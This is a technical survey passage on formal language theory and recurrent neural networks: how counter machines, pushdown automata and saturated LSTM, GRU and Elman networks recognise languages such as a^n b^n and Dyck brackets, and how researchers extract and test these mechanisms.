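# Recovering counter and stack machines from neural networks trained on non-regular languages

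## Languages that no finite automaton recognises, and the machines that do

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its state, after each symbol. Since the early 1990s, researchers have trained such networks to separate strings that obey a simple rule from strings that break it, and have then tried to turn the trained network into an explicit machine or grammar, a step called extraction. If the rule needs only a fixed amount of memory, the natural result is a finite automaton. Rules such as "as many b's as a's" and "every bracket closes in the right order" need more memory than that, so the extracted machine has to include a counter or a stack. It is then less obvious whether the machine describes the rule the designer had in mind, the set of strings the network accepts, or the way the network works inside.

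In formal language theory, an alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them (including the empty string, ε), and a language is any set of strings. The notation a^n means n copies of a in a row, so a^n b^n is the language that contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A trained network's intended language is the one from which the designer drew the training data, and its accepted language is the set of strings it accepts. The two can differ even when every test suggests that they agree. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a network on simple email addresses until it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, then found within seconds that it wrongly accepted `25.net`.

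A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has a finite set of states Q, a start state q0, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. It reads a string from left to right and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. Its only memory is its current state. A DFA recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in that language, and a language is regular if some DFA recognises it.

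One way to extract a DFA from a trained network is to use the network as the teacher in L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query proposes a DFA and asks for a counterexample, a string on which the DFA is wrong, if there is one. L* keeps a table whose rows are prefixes and whose columns are suffixes, and each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state. Once every one-symbol extension of a listed prefix matches an existing row, the table defines a DFA, which L* submits as an equivalence query. A counterexample supplies a new suffix, which splits a state, and L* repeats the process. Weiss and colleagues answer membership queries by running the network on the string. They can't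 answer equivalence queries this way because they would have to run the network on every string. Instead, they compare the proposed DFA with a coarse finite partition of the network's state space, and where the two disagree they run the network to see which is wrong. Every counterexample they find is therefore genuine, but finding none does not prove that the DFA and the network agree.

### Why a^n b^n is not regular

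The test that L* uses to separate states also proves that no DFA recognises a^n b^n. A DFA that did would have to reach different states after reading a^i and a^j whenever i and j differ. If it reached the same state after both, it would either accept both a^i b^i and a^j b^i or reject both, because what a DFA does next depends only on its state and the remaining input. But only a^i b^i is in the language. The prefixes a, aa, aaa and so on would therefore each need a different state, and a DFA has only finitely many.

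The argument needs n to have no upper limit. If the language contains a^n b^n only for n from 1 to N, a DFA exists, and the same test gives its size. The prefixes ε, a, aa, …, a^N need N+1 states. After the first b, all that matters is how many b's have still to come, which is some number from N−1 down to 0, and that makes N more states. None of these can merge: a^N calls for N further b's, more than any state in the second group, and a shorter run of a's can still continue with another a. Everything else goes to a rejecting sink, a state that the machine never leaves. The total is 2N+1 states besides the sink, so 7 for N = 3 and 513 for N = 256. A machine with a counter handles the language without any cap, and it needs one counter and three control states, the sink included. (Control states are the finite part of such a machine's memory.)

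Testing alone cannot show whether a trained network resembles a counter machine or a finite automaton that counts up to a cap N, since any finite set of test results is consistent with a cap at some larger N. The case for the counter machine has to rest on the machine's size, on what the network does with strings longer than those it was trained on, and on what researchers find inside the network. L* has the same difficulty. When Weiss and colleagues applied it to networks trained on balanced brackets, the DFAs it proposed were correct up to some nesting depth, and a typical counterexample raised that depth by one.

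### Counter machines

In *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (1968), Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg worked out what counter machines can do in real time, with exactly one step per input symbol. With unlimited time, a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine. Real-time counter machines are much weaker, but they are closer to a recurrent network, which updates its state once per symbol and must give its answer when the string ends.

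Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, define a version with neural networks in mind, the simplified k-counter machine. It is a tuple ⟨Σ, Q, q0, k, δ, u, F⟩:

- Σ, Q and q0 are the alphabet, the finite set of control states and the start state. There are k counters, each of which holds an integer, possibly negative, and starts at 0.
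- The control sees the counters only through a mask z of k bits, with 0 for a counter that is at zero and 1 for any other value.
- δ: Q × Σ × {0,1}^k → Q gives the next control state.
- u: Σ → {−1, +1, ×0, ×1}^k gives the counter updates. For each symbol, each counter goes down by one, goes up by one, returns to zero or stays as it is.
- F ⊆ Q × {0,1}^k lists the accepting combinations of control state and mask.

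In control state q with counter values n, the machine reads a symbol s and moves to control state δ(q, s, z(n)) and counter values u(s)(n). It checks whether the counters are zero before it updates them.

The machine for a^n b^n (with n at least 1) has control states q_a, q_b and the sink q_r. Each a adds one to the counter and each b subtracts one. The control stays in q_a while it reads a's, moves to q_b at the first b, and drops into the sink if an a follows a b. The only accepting combination is q_b with the counter at zero. Here it is on aabb, and then on aabbb, which is the same run with one more step:

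| Read so far | Control state | Counter | Mask | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | q_a | 0 | 0 | no |
| a | q_a | 1 | 1 | no |
| aa | q_a | 2 | 1 | no |
| aab | q_b | 1 | 1 | no |
| aabb | q_b | 0 | 0 | yes |
| aabbb | q_b | −1 | 1 | no |

The machine uses its control state to enforce the order of the letters and its counter to enforce equal numbers of each. The extra b leaves the control state unchanged but moves the counter past zero, so the machine rejects.

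The definition has two limits: the update u depends on the input symbol alone, and counters move in steps of one. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, shows that together these limits prevent any simplified machine from recognising a^m b^(2m). After m a's and l b's, a counter without resets holds m·u_a + l·u_b, where u_a and u_b are each −1, 0 or 1. A zero check on that sum can compare l with m but never with 2m. Lifting either limit is enough. A machine with larger steps can add 2 for each a and subtract 1 for each b, and a machine whose updates depend on the control state can recognise the language with steps of one. Weiss and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that trained LSTMs, one of the network types they study, do not obey the first limit, since they can learn a^n b a^n, where the same letter must raise the count before the b and lower it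 afterwards.

Merrill calls the machine without these limits the general counter machine, and finds that several changes to its definition leave the class of languages it accepts unchanged. Steps can be limited to one, provided that the update may still depend on the control state. Checks such as "is the counter at most 5?" can be added to the check for zero, and control states can be removed. To replace steps of up to d by steps of one, the machine stores the counter value divided by d, rounded down, in its counter and the remainder in its control state. To remove control states, it adds a counter for each state and uses these counters as flags. Some information can therefore be stored in either counters or control states, so an extracted machine can accept exactly the right language while dividing information between the two very differently from the network.

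Fischer and colleagues prove that counter machines can recognise more languages if they can reset a counter to zero in one step, which the original machines could not do. In their example language, each string is a series of blocks, and each block is a run of 0s followed by at least one 1 and at most as many 1s as 0s. At the end of each block, the machine must clear whatever is left on the counter in one step. Fischer and colleagues also prove that each additional counter allows the machines to recognise more languages.

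### Stacks, and a hierarchy that counters cut across

A pushdown automaton has a stack instead of counters. It can push a symbol onto the stack or pop the top symbol off, and it can read only the top symbol. The control state, the input symbol and the top of the stack determine its next move. If they may allow several moves instead of one, pushdown automata recognise exactly the context-free languages, which are those with a grammar whose rules rewrite one symbol regardless of its surroundings. For example, the rules S → aSb and S → ab generate a^n b^n. In Noam Chomsky's hierarchy, the regular languages lie inside the context-free languages, which lie (apart from a technicality about the empty string) inside the larger class of context-sensitive languages.

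A counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol, so only its height matters. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines counter automata this way. The height must be able to grow with the input. According to *Tight bounds for the space complexity of nonregular language recognition* (2011), no deterministic real-time machine with a single counter recognises a non-regular language if the counter grows more slowly than the length of the string.

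The test languages in this field are few, and most of them come from brackets:

| Language | Its strings | In it | Not in it | Context-free? | Real-time counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | n a's, then n b's | aabb | aabbb | yes | 1 |
| a^n b^n c^n | n of each letter, in that order | aabbcc | aabbc | no | 2 |
| Marked palindromes | a string of a's and b's, the marker x, the same string reversed | abxba | abxab | yes | no number is enough |
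| Dyck-1 | correctly nested brackets of one kind | `(())()` | `())(` | yes | 1 |
| Dyck-2 | correctly nested brackets of two kinds | `([])` | `([)]` | yes | no number is enough |
| Shuffle-k | k Dyck-1 languages, each with its own brackets, interleaved in any way | `([)]` | `(]` | not for k ≥ 2 | k |

For a^n b^n c^n, each a raises the first counter, each b lowers the first and raises the second, and each c lowers the second. The control states keep the letters in order, and the machine accepts if both counters end at zero. On aabbcc the counters run through (1,0), (2,0), (1,1), (0,2), (0,1) and (0,0). Each additional letter requires one more counter and one more control state. A single stack cannot recognise this language, because matching the b's against the a's pops everything stored for the a's and leaves nothing to check the c's against. The rigorous proof uses the pumping lemma, which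 states that every long enough string in a context-free language contains two stretches, close together and not both empty, that can be repeated the same number of times without leaving the language. In a^n b^n c^n, repeating such stretches changes at most two of the three counts.

A pushdown automaton, by contrast, can recognise marked palindromes, while a counter machine that takes one step per symbol cannot. The pushdown automaton pushes each letter until it reaches the marker x, then pops one letter for each that it reads, checking that they match. Weiss and colleagues (2018) prove that counters fail, using an argument similar to one from 1968. After m symbols each counter holds a value between −m and m, so a machine with |Q| control states and k counters can be in at most |Q|·(2m+1)^k configurations. There are 2^m strings of a's and b's of that length. With three control states and two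 counters, the strings already outnumber the configurations at m = 11, by 2,048 to 1,587. Two different strings v and w must therefore lead to the same configuration. If each is followed by x and then v reversed, the machine must accept both results or reject both, although only the one starting with v is a palindrome. Adding counters only increases the length at which this happens. Allowing more time does help, but Fischer and colleagues show that a counter machine reading the input once needs exponential time for a language of this kind, however many counters it has.

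Real-time counter machines thus recognise at least one language that is not context-free, but fail to recognise at least one that is. Showing that a network is more powerful than a finite automaton therefore does not establish its place in the Chomsky hierarchy. To distinguish a network that uses counters from one that uses a stack, the test languages must include at least one non-context-free language that counter machines recognise and at least one context-free language that they do not.

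### Why order matters for two kinds of bracket

A machine with one counter can recognise Dyck-1 by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string is in the language if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. The machine must check for zero in the middle of the string as well as at the end, because `())(` also ends at zero, and the machine can reject it only by going to the sink when a closing bracket arrives with the counter at zero. The counter may also change direction any number of times, whereas a^n b^n needs only one change. Suzgun and colleagues call this dynamic counting and treat it as the harder test.

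In a shuffle, each kind of bracket must balance independently of the others, so the machine runs the Dyck-1 check separately for each kind. With k kinds, it needs at least k counters. After at most n opening brackets, the valid continuations depend on k separate totals, which can take on the order of n^k combinations, whereas k−1 counters have only on the order of n^(k−1) configurations. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) also describes the procedure with k stacks, one for each kind of bracket, whose depths are the counter values. Each stack holds only one kind of symbol, so it is equivalent to a counter, and a "stack" in this sense is not evidence of the memory that Dyck-2 requires.

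Dyck-2 uses the same symbols as the shuffle of two Dyck-1 languages, and every Dyck-2 string is also in the shuffle. The difference shows after `([` and `[(`. Both leave one round and one square bracket open, so a pair of depth counters stands at (1,1) in either case. In the shuffle the two prefixes are interchangeable. In Dyck-2 the first must close with `])` and the second with `)]`. Using the counters more cleverly does not rescue the machine, because the palindrome argument applies unchanged: there are 2^m strings of m opening brackets, and each has a closing sequence of its own. A stack stores the order directly, since the bracket that must close next is always on top. (The shuffle, in turn, defeats the stack. Its strings with i round opening brackets, j square ones, i round closing ones and j square ones form a language that is not context-free.)

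Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1963 that every context-free language can be made from some Dyck-k by intersecting it with a regular language and then replacing each symbol with a fixed string. Suzgun and colleagues explain that two kinds of bracket are enough to encode k kinds. Each original bracket becomes a block of about log2 k brackets, which makes the nesting deeper by the same factor. A network that recognised Dyck-2 at every depth would therefore have the core of a general context-free memory. If the depth is limited, a DFA is again enough, although it needs many states.

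Recognising nested structure does not always require a stack, though. In Polish notation each operator comes before its operands, so 2 × 3 + 4 becomes + × 2 3 4 and no brackets are needed. Fischer and colleagues recognise the well-formed expressions with one counter, which starts at zero. They subtract one for each operand and add n−1 for each operator that takes n operands. The expression is well formed if the counter first goes below zero on the last symbol, as it does in the example, where its values are 1, 2, 1, 0, −1. Yet Merrill proves that no real-time counter machine can tell which Boolean expressions in this notation are true, because p operators in a row can represent at least 2^p different functions of the values that follow. A machine can therefore accept exactly the right strings while storing only one number about their structure. The same could be true of a network, which is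 a reason to be careful about inferring a grammar from accurate classification alone.

### The networks

Most of the experiments on these languages use three kinds of recurrent network: the Elman network (also called the simple recurrent network), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM). In the equations below, x_t is the vector that encodes the t-th symbol, and h_t is the state after reading it. The W's and U's are weight matrices and the b's are bias vectors, all learned in training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that scales another vector. The notation follows Weiss and colleagues' 2018 paper.

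| Network | Part | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | hidden state | h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b) |
| GRU | update gate | z_t = σ(W^z x_t + U^z h_(t−1) + b^z) |
| | reset gate | r_t = σ(W^r x_t + U^r h_(t−1) + b^r) |
| | candidate state | h̃_t = tanh(W^h x_t + U^h (r_t ∘ h_(t−1)) + b^h) |
| | hidden state | h_t = z_t ∘ h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) ∘ h̃_t |
| LSTM | forget gate | f_t = σ(W^f x_t + U^f h_(t−1) + b^f) |
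| | input gate | i_t = σ(W^i x_t + U^i h_(t−1) + b^i) |
| | output gate | o_t = σ(W^o x_t + U^o h_(t−1) + b^o) |
| | candidate value | c̃_t = tanh(W^c x_t + U^c h_(t−1) + b^c) |
| | memory cell | c_t = f_t ∘ c_(t−1) + i_t ∘ c̃_t |
| | hidden state | h_t = o_t ∘ g(c_t), where g is tanh or the identity |

Researchers turn any of these into a recogniser by adding a small classifier that maps the state after the last symbol to accept or reject. Suzgun and colleagues use another method, which goes back to Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The network predicts after every symbol which symbols may come next, and it accepts the string only if all those predictions are right. The two methods require different outputs from the network. The string `([])` belongs to both Dyck-2 and the shuffle, so a classifier should accept it in either case. But after `([`, a network predicting the next symbol should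 allow only `]` as a closing bracket for Dyck-2, and either `]` or `)` for the shuffle.

All three networks can recognise any regular language. The GRU and the LSTM contain the Elman network as a special case, with the gates fixed at constant values (for the GRU, z_t = 0 and r_t = 1). For non-regular languages, the important difference is whether the state is bounded. The Elman state is the output of a tanh, and the GRU state is a weighted average of its old value and another tanh, so both stay between −1 and 1. The LSTM's forget and input gates are independent of each other. When both are near 1, the memory cell keeps its old value and adds up to 1 at each step, so it can grow without limit, which allows an LSTM to act as a counter machine. An Elman network that uses max(0, ·) instead of tanh also has an unbounded state.

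## How a recurrent network can count

A recurrent network counts if some dimension of its state, called a counting cell, rises and falls with the number of certain symbols it has read. There are two well-studied ways to get a counting cell. An LSTM can add or subtract a fixed amount at each step, so that the cell holds the count itself. A network whose state has to stay between −1 and 1 can instead move its state part of the way towards some point for each a and undo the move for each b. Both can give the right answers on the same strings, but the second tolerates much less error.

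### Addition in the LSTM

For a single dimension, the LSTM's memory cell follows c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·c̃_t. Weiss and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, turn this into a counter by pushing the forget gate f and the input gate i so close to 0 or 1 that they act as switches (saturated gates), and the candidate c̃ close to +1 or −1:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
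| Count up | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| Count down | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | either | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | either | 0 |
| Overwrite | 0 | 1 | ±1 | ±1 |

The first four rows are the counter updates of the simplified counter machine. The gates and the candidate depend on the previous hidden state as well as the current symbol, so an LSTM can also learn a^n b a^n.

A classifier can test whether the count is zero from the output, h_t = o_t·g(c_t), where g is tanh or the identity. In both cases g(0) is 0, and every other whole number gives an output of size at least tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so the classifier can accept when h_t lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

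To see this with real numbers, take an LSTM with one cell and encode a as (1, 0) and b as (0, 1). Set all the weights on the previous state to 0. Give each of the three gates a bias of 10 and no other weights, so that each gate always equals σ(10) = 0.99995. Give the candidate the weights (10, −10), so that it is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, to eight decimal places. The update is then c_t = 0.99995·(c_(t−1) ± 1), and on aabb, followed by one more b, it gives:

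| Symbol | Exact count | Cell c | Output h | Between −0.5 and 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1.0000 | 0.7615 | no |
| a | 2 | 1.9999 | 0.9640 | no |
| b | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.7615 | no |
| b | 0 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 | yes |
| b | −1 | −1.0001 | −0.7616 | no |

The small remainder after the fourth symbol comes from a forget gate slightly below 1, and it grows with the length of the string.

This cell ignores the order of the letters, so abab also passes. Two more cells can supply the control state. The first goes to 1 at the first b and stays there, and the second goes to 1 if an a arrives after that. The network accepts if the first cell is 1, the second is 0 and the counter is zero, which corresponds to the state q_b with an empty counter in the machine for a^n b^n.

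The classifier in this example needs two thresholds, one on each side of zero. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, show that an LSTM can manage with one, because its gates can respond to the count while the string is still coming in. They fix the forget and output gates at 1 and set the input gate to

i_t = σ(10N·h_(t−1) − 2N·[x_t = b] + N),

where N is a very large number and the bracket is 1 for a b and 0 for an a. On an a the sum is positive, so the gate opens and the cell goes up by one. On a b with the cell at zero, the sum is −N and the gate stays shut. On a b with the cell at 1 or more, h is at least 0.76, the sum is at least 6.6N, and the cell goes down by one. On aabbb the cell therefore runs through 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 and never goes negative. A second cell adds one for each b that arrives when the first is at zero, so it counts the surplus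 b's. For strings of a's followed by b's, the two outputs add up to zero if the numbers are equal and to something positive otherwise, and a single threshold can separate those cases.

### Why most of the other networks cannot add

In a tanh Elman network, the whole state passes through tanh at every step. Suppose a unit keeps its old value with a weight of 1 and adds 0.1 for each a, so that h_t = tanh(h_(t−1) + 0.1). Its first values are 0.100, 0.197 and 0.289. The increases keep shrinking, and the unit stalls near 0.61, where tanh reduces the value by as much as the input adds. A smaller increment delays the stall, but the weights then fix the counter's range in advance. Weiss and colleagues argue that training could find increments small enough for the counts in the training data, but that the counter would fail soon beyond that range.

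An LSTM on a real computer also has finitely many states. But a cell that stores whole numbers can count higher with the same weights, needing one more bit each time the largest count doubles, whereas a unit that has to fit every count between −1 and 1 in equal steps needs new weights.

An Elman network might instead spread the count over several units, with the sign of each unit standing for a binary digit. Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer network cannot do this with three or more digits if one symbol must raise the count and another must lower it. Each symbol adds its own constant to the same weighted sum of the old state, so the two results differ by the same amount whatever the old state was. The tanh applied afterwards doesn't change their signs. Counting up from 1 gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so the "up" constant for the middle digit must be larger than the "down"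 constant. Counting up from 3 gives 100 and counting down gives 010, so it must also be smaller. Extra units for intermediate results don't help, because the contradiction concerns the middle digit alone.

In the GRU, h_t = z_t·h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t)·h̃_t, where a single gate, z, replaces the LSTM's forget and input gates. Keeping all of the old value requires z = 1, which gives the new term a weight of 0. Any value of z between 0 and 1 averages the two, so the GRU cannot add the new term to the full old value. An LSTM with coupled gates, i_t = 1 − f_t, which is a common way to save parameters, cannot do this either, because its two gates can never both equal 1.

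An Elman network that uses ReLU, max(0, ·), instead of tanh can count by addition because its units' values have no upper limit. The values cannot fall below zero, so a single unit that went up by one for each a and down by one for each b would be at zero after both aabb and aabbb. Weiss and colleagues therefore use two units per counter, one for the increases and one for the decreases, and compare their difference with zero. On aabb, the two units take the values (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The construction does not include a way to reset a counter in one step. The network has no gate that could multiply an old value by 0 on one symbol and by 1 on the next. Weiss and colleagues also say these networks are notoriously hard to train because their gradients tend to explode.

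Even in the LSTM, the usual tanh on the output limits how the rest of the network can use the count. The network can still test for zero, because tanh maps 0 and 1 to 0 and 0.76. But it maps 2 and 3 to 0.964 and 0.995, and from 10 upwards it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. An LSTM that counted the a's in one cell and the b's in another would soon be unable to compare them, while one that keeps the difference in a single cell only has to test for zero. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (Dave, Giles and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection to counting arguments that look only at the memory cell. A classifier receives the hidden state, so it cannot use the count in the cell once successive hidden states differ by less than the classifier's precision. Peephole connections avoid the tanh by feeding the memory cell directly to the gates. Weiss and colleagues treat them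 as equivalent to setting g to the identity, and with them the LSTM can compare two counters reliably.

### Counting by contraction and expansion

Elman networks learned to handle a^n b^n long before this comparison with LSTMs. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained a recurrent network to predict each symbol of a^n b^n that the earlier symbols determine, with n from 1 to 12. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, analysed how such a network counts up and down. Their explanation uses fixed points, which are states that do not change when the network reads a particular symbol. The state moves towards one fixed point as the network reads a's, often jumping from side to side, and away from another as it reads b's. The distance remaining after the last a encodes n, and the b's expand that distance until the state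 crosses a boundary at which the network predicts the end of the run.

A one-dimensional version needs only a number v that starts at 1. Each a halves v and each b doubles it, so the fixed point is 0 for both symbols. The string balances if v ends at 1. On aabb, v goes through 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With one more b it ends at 2, and without the last b it ends at 0.5.

A tanh unit can come close to this because the tanh curve is steep in the middle and flat towards the ends. If the unit's weight on its own old value is 2, each update multiplies a small difference in that value by 2(1 − h_t²). This factor is 2 near h_t = 0 and a half near h_t = 0.87, so a symbol can expand differences by keeping the unit near 0 or contract them by pushing it towards 0.87. Moving between the two regions without losing the count takes some coordination, which is easier with two or more hidden units.

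In the halving example, the value after n a's is 2^(−n), and the next a changes it by half of that, which is about 0.0001 at n = 12. Some shrinking is unavoidable in any bounded counter, because if the values for 0 to n all lie between −1 and 1, at least two of them are within 2/n of each other. Contraction makes the steps shrink much faster than that, and the expansion then magnifies any errors. An error of 0.001 after ten a's grows to 1.024 after ten b's, which is larger than the gap between a balanced string and an unbalanced one. In an LSTM cell with a forget gate of 1, the same error would stay at 0.001.

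The expansion must also match the contraction. If each b multiplied v by 1.98 instead of 2, a balanced string would end at 0.99^n, which is closer to 0.5 than to 1 once n reaches 29. *Watching the Transients* (Rodriguez and Elman, 1999) therefore describes the simple recurrent network as a limited counter.

A GRU can do the halving exactly, with z_t = 1/2 and a candidate of 0. Weiss and colleagues point out that it cannot do the doubling in the same way, so it would have to count down in a second dimension. They also expect such schemes to be hard to learn, because the gates must hold precise intermediate values, whereas a saturated gate stays near 0 or 1 even if its weights change a little. Evidence from Elman networks supports this expectation. In *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, Tonkes, Blair and Wiles fixed some of a network's weights at values from a successful network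 and trained the rest. They found that fixing similar sets of weights could have very different effects on learning.

In the halving example, −log2 v is a whole number that goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b. A counter machine therefore also describes this mechanism fairly, over the range in which the arithmetic holds, but finding the counter requires the right change of coordinates. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, contrast this mechanism with the way recurrent networks imitate a finite automaton, in which each state corresponds to a region of the network's state space. Here the count is in the path the network takes toward a fixed point, so a method that groups nearby states will merge the large counts first. The same approach extends beyond a^n b^n. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*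 reports solutions in which networks also copy and store counts.

### Saturated networks

Networks can thus count in ways that are hard to keep stable, and a theory of what they can do must either include or exclude these. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, excludes them by multiplying every weight and bias in a network by a number N and letting N go to infinity. A gate then tends to 1 if the weighted sum inside it is positive and to 0 if it is negative. (The limit does not force the gate to 0 or 1 if the sum is exactly zero, but Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, sets this case aside because it has measure zero.) The result is a saturated network, which accepts a language if its output tends to 1 for every string in the language and to 0 for every other string. The analysis also assumes one step per input symbol and about log n bits of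 memory per cell on strings of length n.

Counting the states that a saturated network can reach separates the architectures:

- A saturated Elman unit is the output of a tanh, so it is −1 or 1. With k units there are at most 2^k states, however long the string.
- A saturated GRU unit either keeps its old value or takes a new one of −1 or 1. Since it starts at 0, it has three possible values, and k units have at most 3^k states.
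- A saturated LSTM cell multiplies its old value by 0 or 1 and adds −1, 0 or 1. After n symbols it can hold any whole number from −n to n, so k cells have at most (2n+1)^k combinations.

With three units and an input of 100 symbols, a saturated Elman network can reach at most 8 states, a GRU 27 and an LSTM about 8.1 million. The limits for the Elman network and the GRU do not depend on the input length n, so both are finite automata when saturated. The LSTM's limit grows only as a power of n, so a saturated LSTM cannot recognize marked palindromes, for the same reason that a counter machine cannot.

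It is less clear exactly which languages the saturated LSTM accepts. The construction with saturated gates shows that it can accept the simplified counter languages. The version of Merrill's paper in the 2019 proceedings *Deep Learning and Formal Languages*, edited by Eisner, Gallé and colleagues, gave the real-time counter languages as an upper bound. Merrill later replaced these with the larger class of languages that a machine can recognise in real time with about log n bits of memory, and explained that whether the first claim holds depends on how one defines a counter language. The output tanh(c) has no weights inside it, so scaling up the weights does not saturate it. With exact arithmetic, a saturated gate can therefore still compare the values of two cells, and a counter machine limited to zero tests has no such operation.

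### Counting and reacting to the count

Merrill and colleagues classify networks by their amount of memory and also by whether a weighted finite automaton can compute each dimension of the state. A weighted finite automaton has a number on each transition, and a state may have several transitions for the same symbol. The automaton multiplies the numbers along each path that reads the string, then adds up the results. It can count a's with two states. Each path crosses from the first state to the second on one of the a's, so there is one path for each a, and if every transition has the number 1, the total is the number of a's. Merrill and colleagues prove that the saturated LSTM can compute functions that no weighted finite automaton can.

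Their proof uses a table like the one in L*, with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns, except that each cell holds a number: the value of the function on the prefix followed by the suffix. A weighted finite automaton for the function exists if and only if the table has finite rank, which means that a finite number of rows generates all the others by addition and scaling. Take the function max(0, i − j) on a^i b^j, which is what the LSTM cell that stops at zero computes. For prefixes ε, a, aa and aaa and suffixes ε, b, bb and bbb, the rows are:

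| | ε | b | bb | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each new row has a non-zero entry in a column where all the earlier rows have zeros, so no combination of those rows can produce it, and the rank grows without limit.

The quasi-recurrent network, or QRNN, resembles an LSTM, but its gates depend only on the last few input symbols and not on the previous state. It can count as high as an LSTM, but its count cannot influence its own updates. Merrill and colleagues prove that a saturated QRNN with a single linear threshold cannot recognise a^n b^n, although a two-layer classifier solves the problem. For the language of strings that begin with a^n b^n (n at least 1) and continue in any way, no classifier is enough. Suppose j is well above the length of the QRNN's window, and consider the strings a^j b^j a^j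 b^j a^j b^j and a^j b^(j−1) a^j b^(j+1) a^j b^j. Only the first is in the language, but the two contain the same windows in a different order, so a counter that only adds reaches the same total on both. A counter that the network resets or overwrites also ends up the same, because the shared ending repeats all the relevant windows. An LSTM can tell the strings apart because its gates depend on its previous state, which lets it record that the counts matched at the end of the first run of b's and keep that record.

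These theorems are about saturated networks, and Merrill and colleagues leave the extension to ordinary ones to future work. They did train ordinary networks, and the results broadly agreed with the theory. In the first round, they accidentally used a QRNN with coupled gates (i_t = 1 − f_t) on the language of strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by less than 5. It failed to reach full accuracy even at the training length of 64. With independent gates it reached 100% at that length, though as strings got longer, its accuracy still dropped sooner than the other networks' did.

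### What the limit leaves out

Trained networks have finite weights, but Merrill proves that if a saturated network accepts a language, then for any length there are finite weights with which the ordinary network classifies every shorter string correctly. The weights may have to grow with the length. The one-cell LSTM traced above, with weights and biases of 10, makes its first mistake on strings of a's followed by b's at n = 100, where it accepts a^100 b^99. With 20 in place of 10, the first mistake comes near n = 15,000, assuming exact arithmetic. So any particular network only approximates the saturated machine and can accept a different language.

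Training may move networks in this direction. Merrill argues in the 2021 survey that weights tend to grow during long training, which has much the same effect as raising N, although a step size that shrinks quickly enough would stop the growth. The survey also cites Chihiro Shibata and colleagues, who found that the gates of LSTMs trained on natural language cluster tightly around discrete values.

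Counting by contraction, on the other hand, disappears in the limit, because multiplying the weights turns a smoothly halving unit into one that jumps between −1 and 1. The saturated theory therefore classes the Elman network and the GRU as finite automata, even though both can learn to count over a considerable range. In Merrill's experiments, some small networks of both kinds counted correctly on strings longer than those in training, but they lost the ability when he added a little random noise to their states, while the LSTM kept it. The theory is therefore a better guide to which counters survive noise than to which strings a network will classify correctly without noise.

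## Whether trained networks count

Some weights make a network count, but training might not find them. Accuracy on strings longer than those in training is the weakest evidence that a trained network counts, since a finite automaton that counts up to a high enough cap would be just as accurate. A cell whose value follows the count is stronger evidence. Researchers check for this by plotting the cell, or by decoding, which means fitting a simple formula that computes the count from the network's state. Even then, the network might hold the count in that cell but reach its answer some other way. To rule this out, researchers can intervene by changing the cell's value partway through a string and checking whether the answer shifts as a counter's would.

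### Counting up once and down once

Gers and Schmidhuber reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001) that LSTMs did better on context-free languages than earlier networks, including some hardwired or specialised for the task. As far as Gers and Schmidhuber knew, LSTMs were the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language, a^n b^n c^n.

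*Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, a 2002 follow-up by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, gives detailed figures for that language. Their LSTM had two memory cells and peephole connections. After each symbol, it predicted what could come next, including a special end-of-string symbol. They trained and tested it only on correct strings, but a network that accepts a^n b^n c^n also rejects the same string with one c too few or too many, because it has to predict another c after each of the first n−1 c's and the end symbol after the last one.

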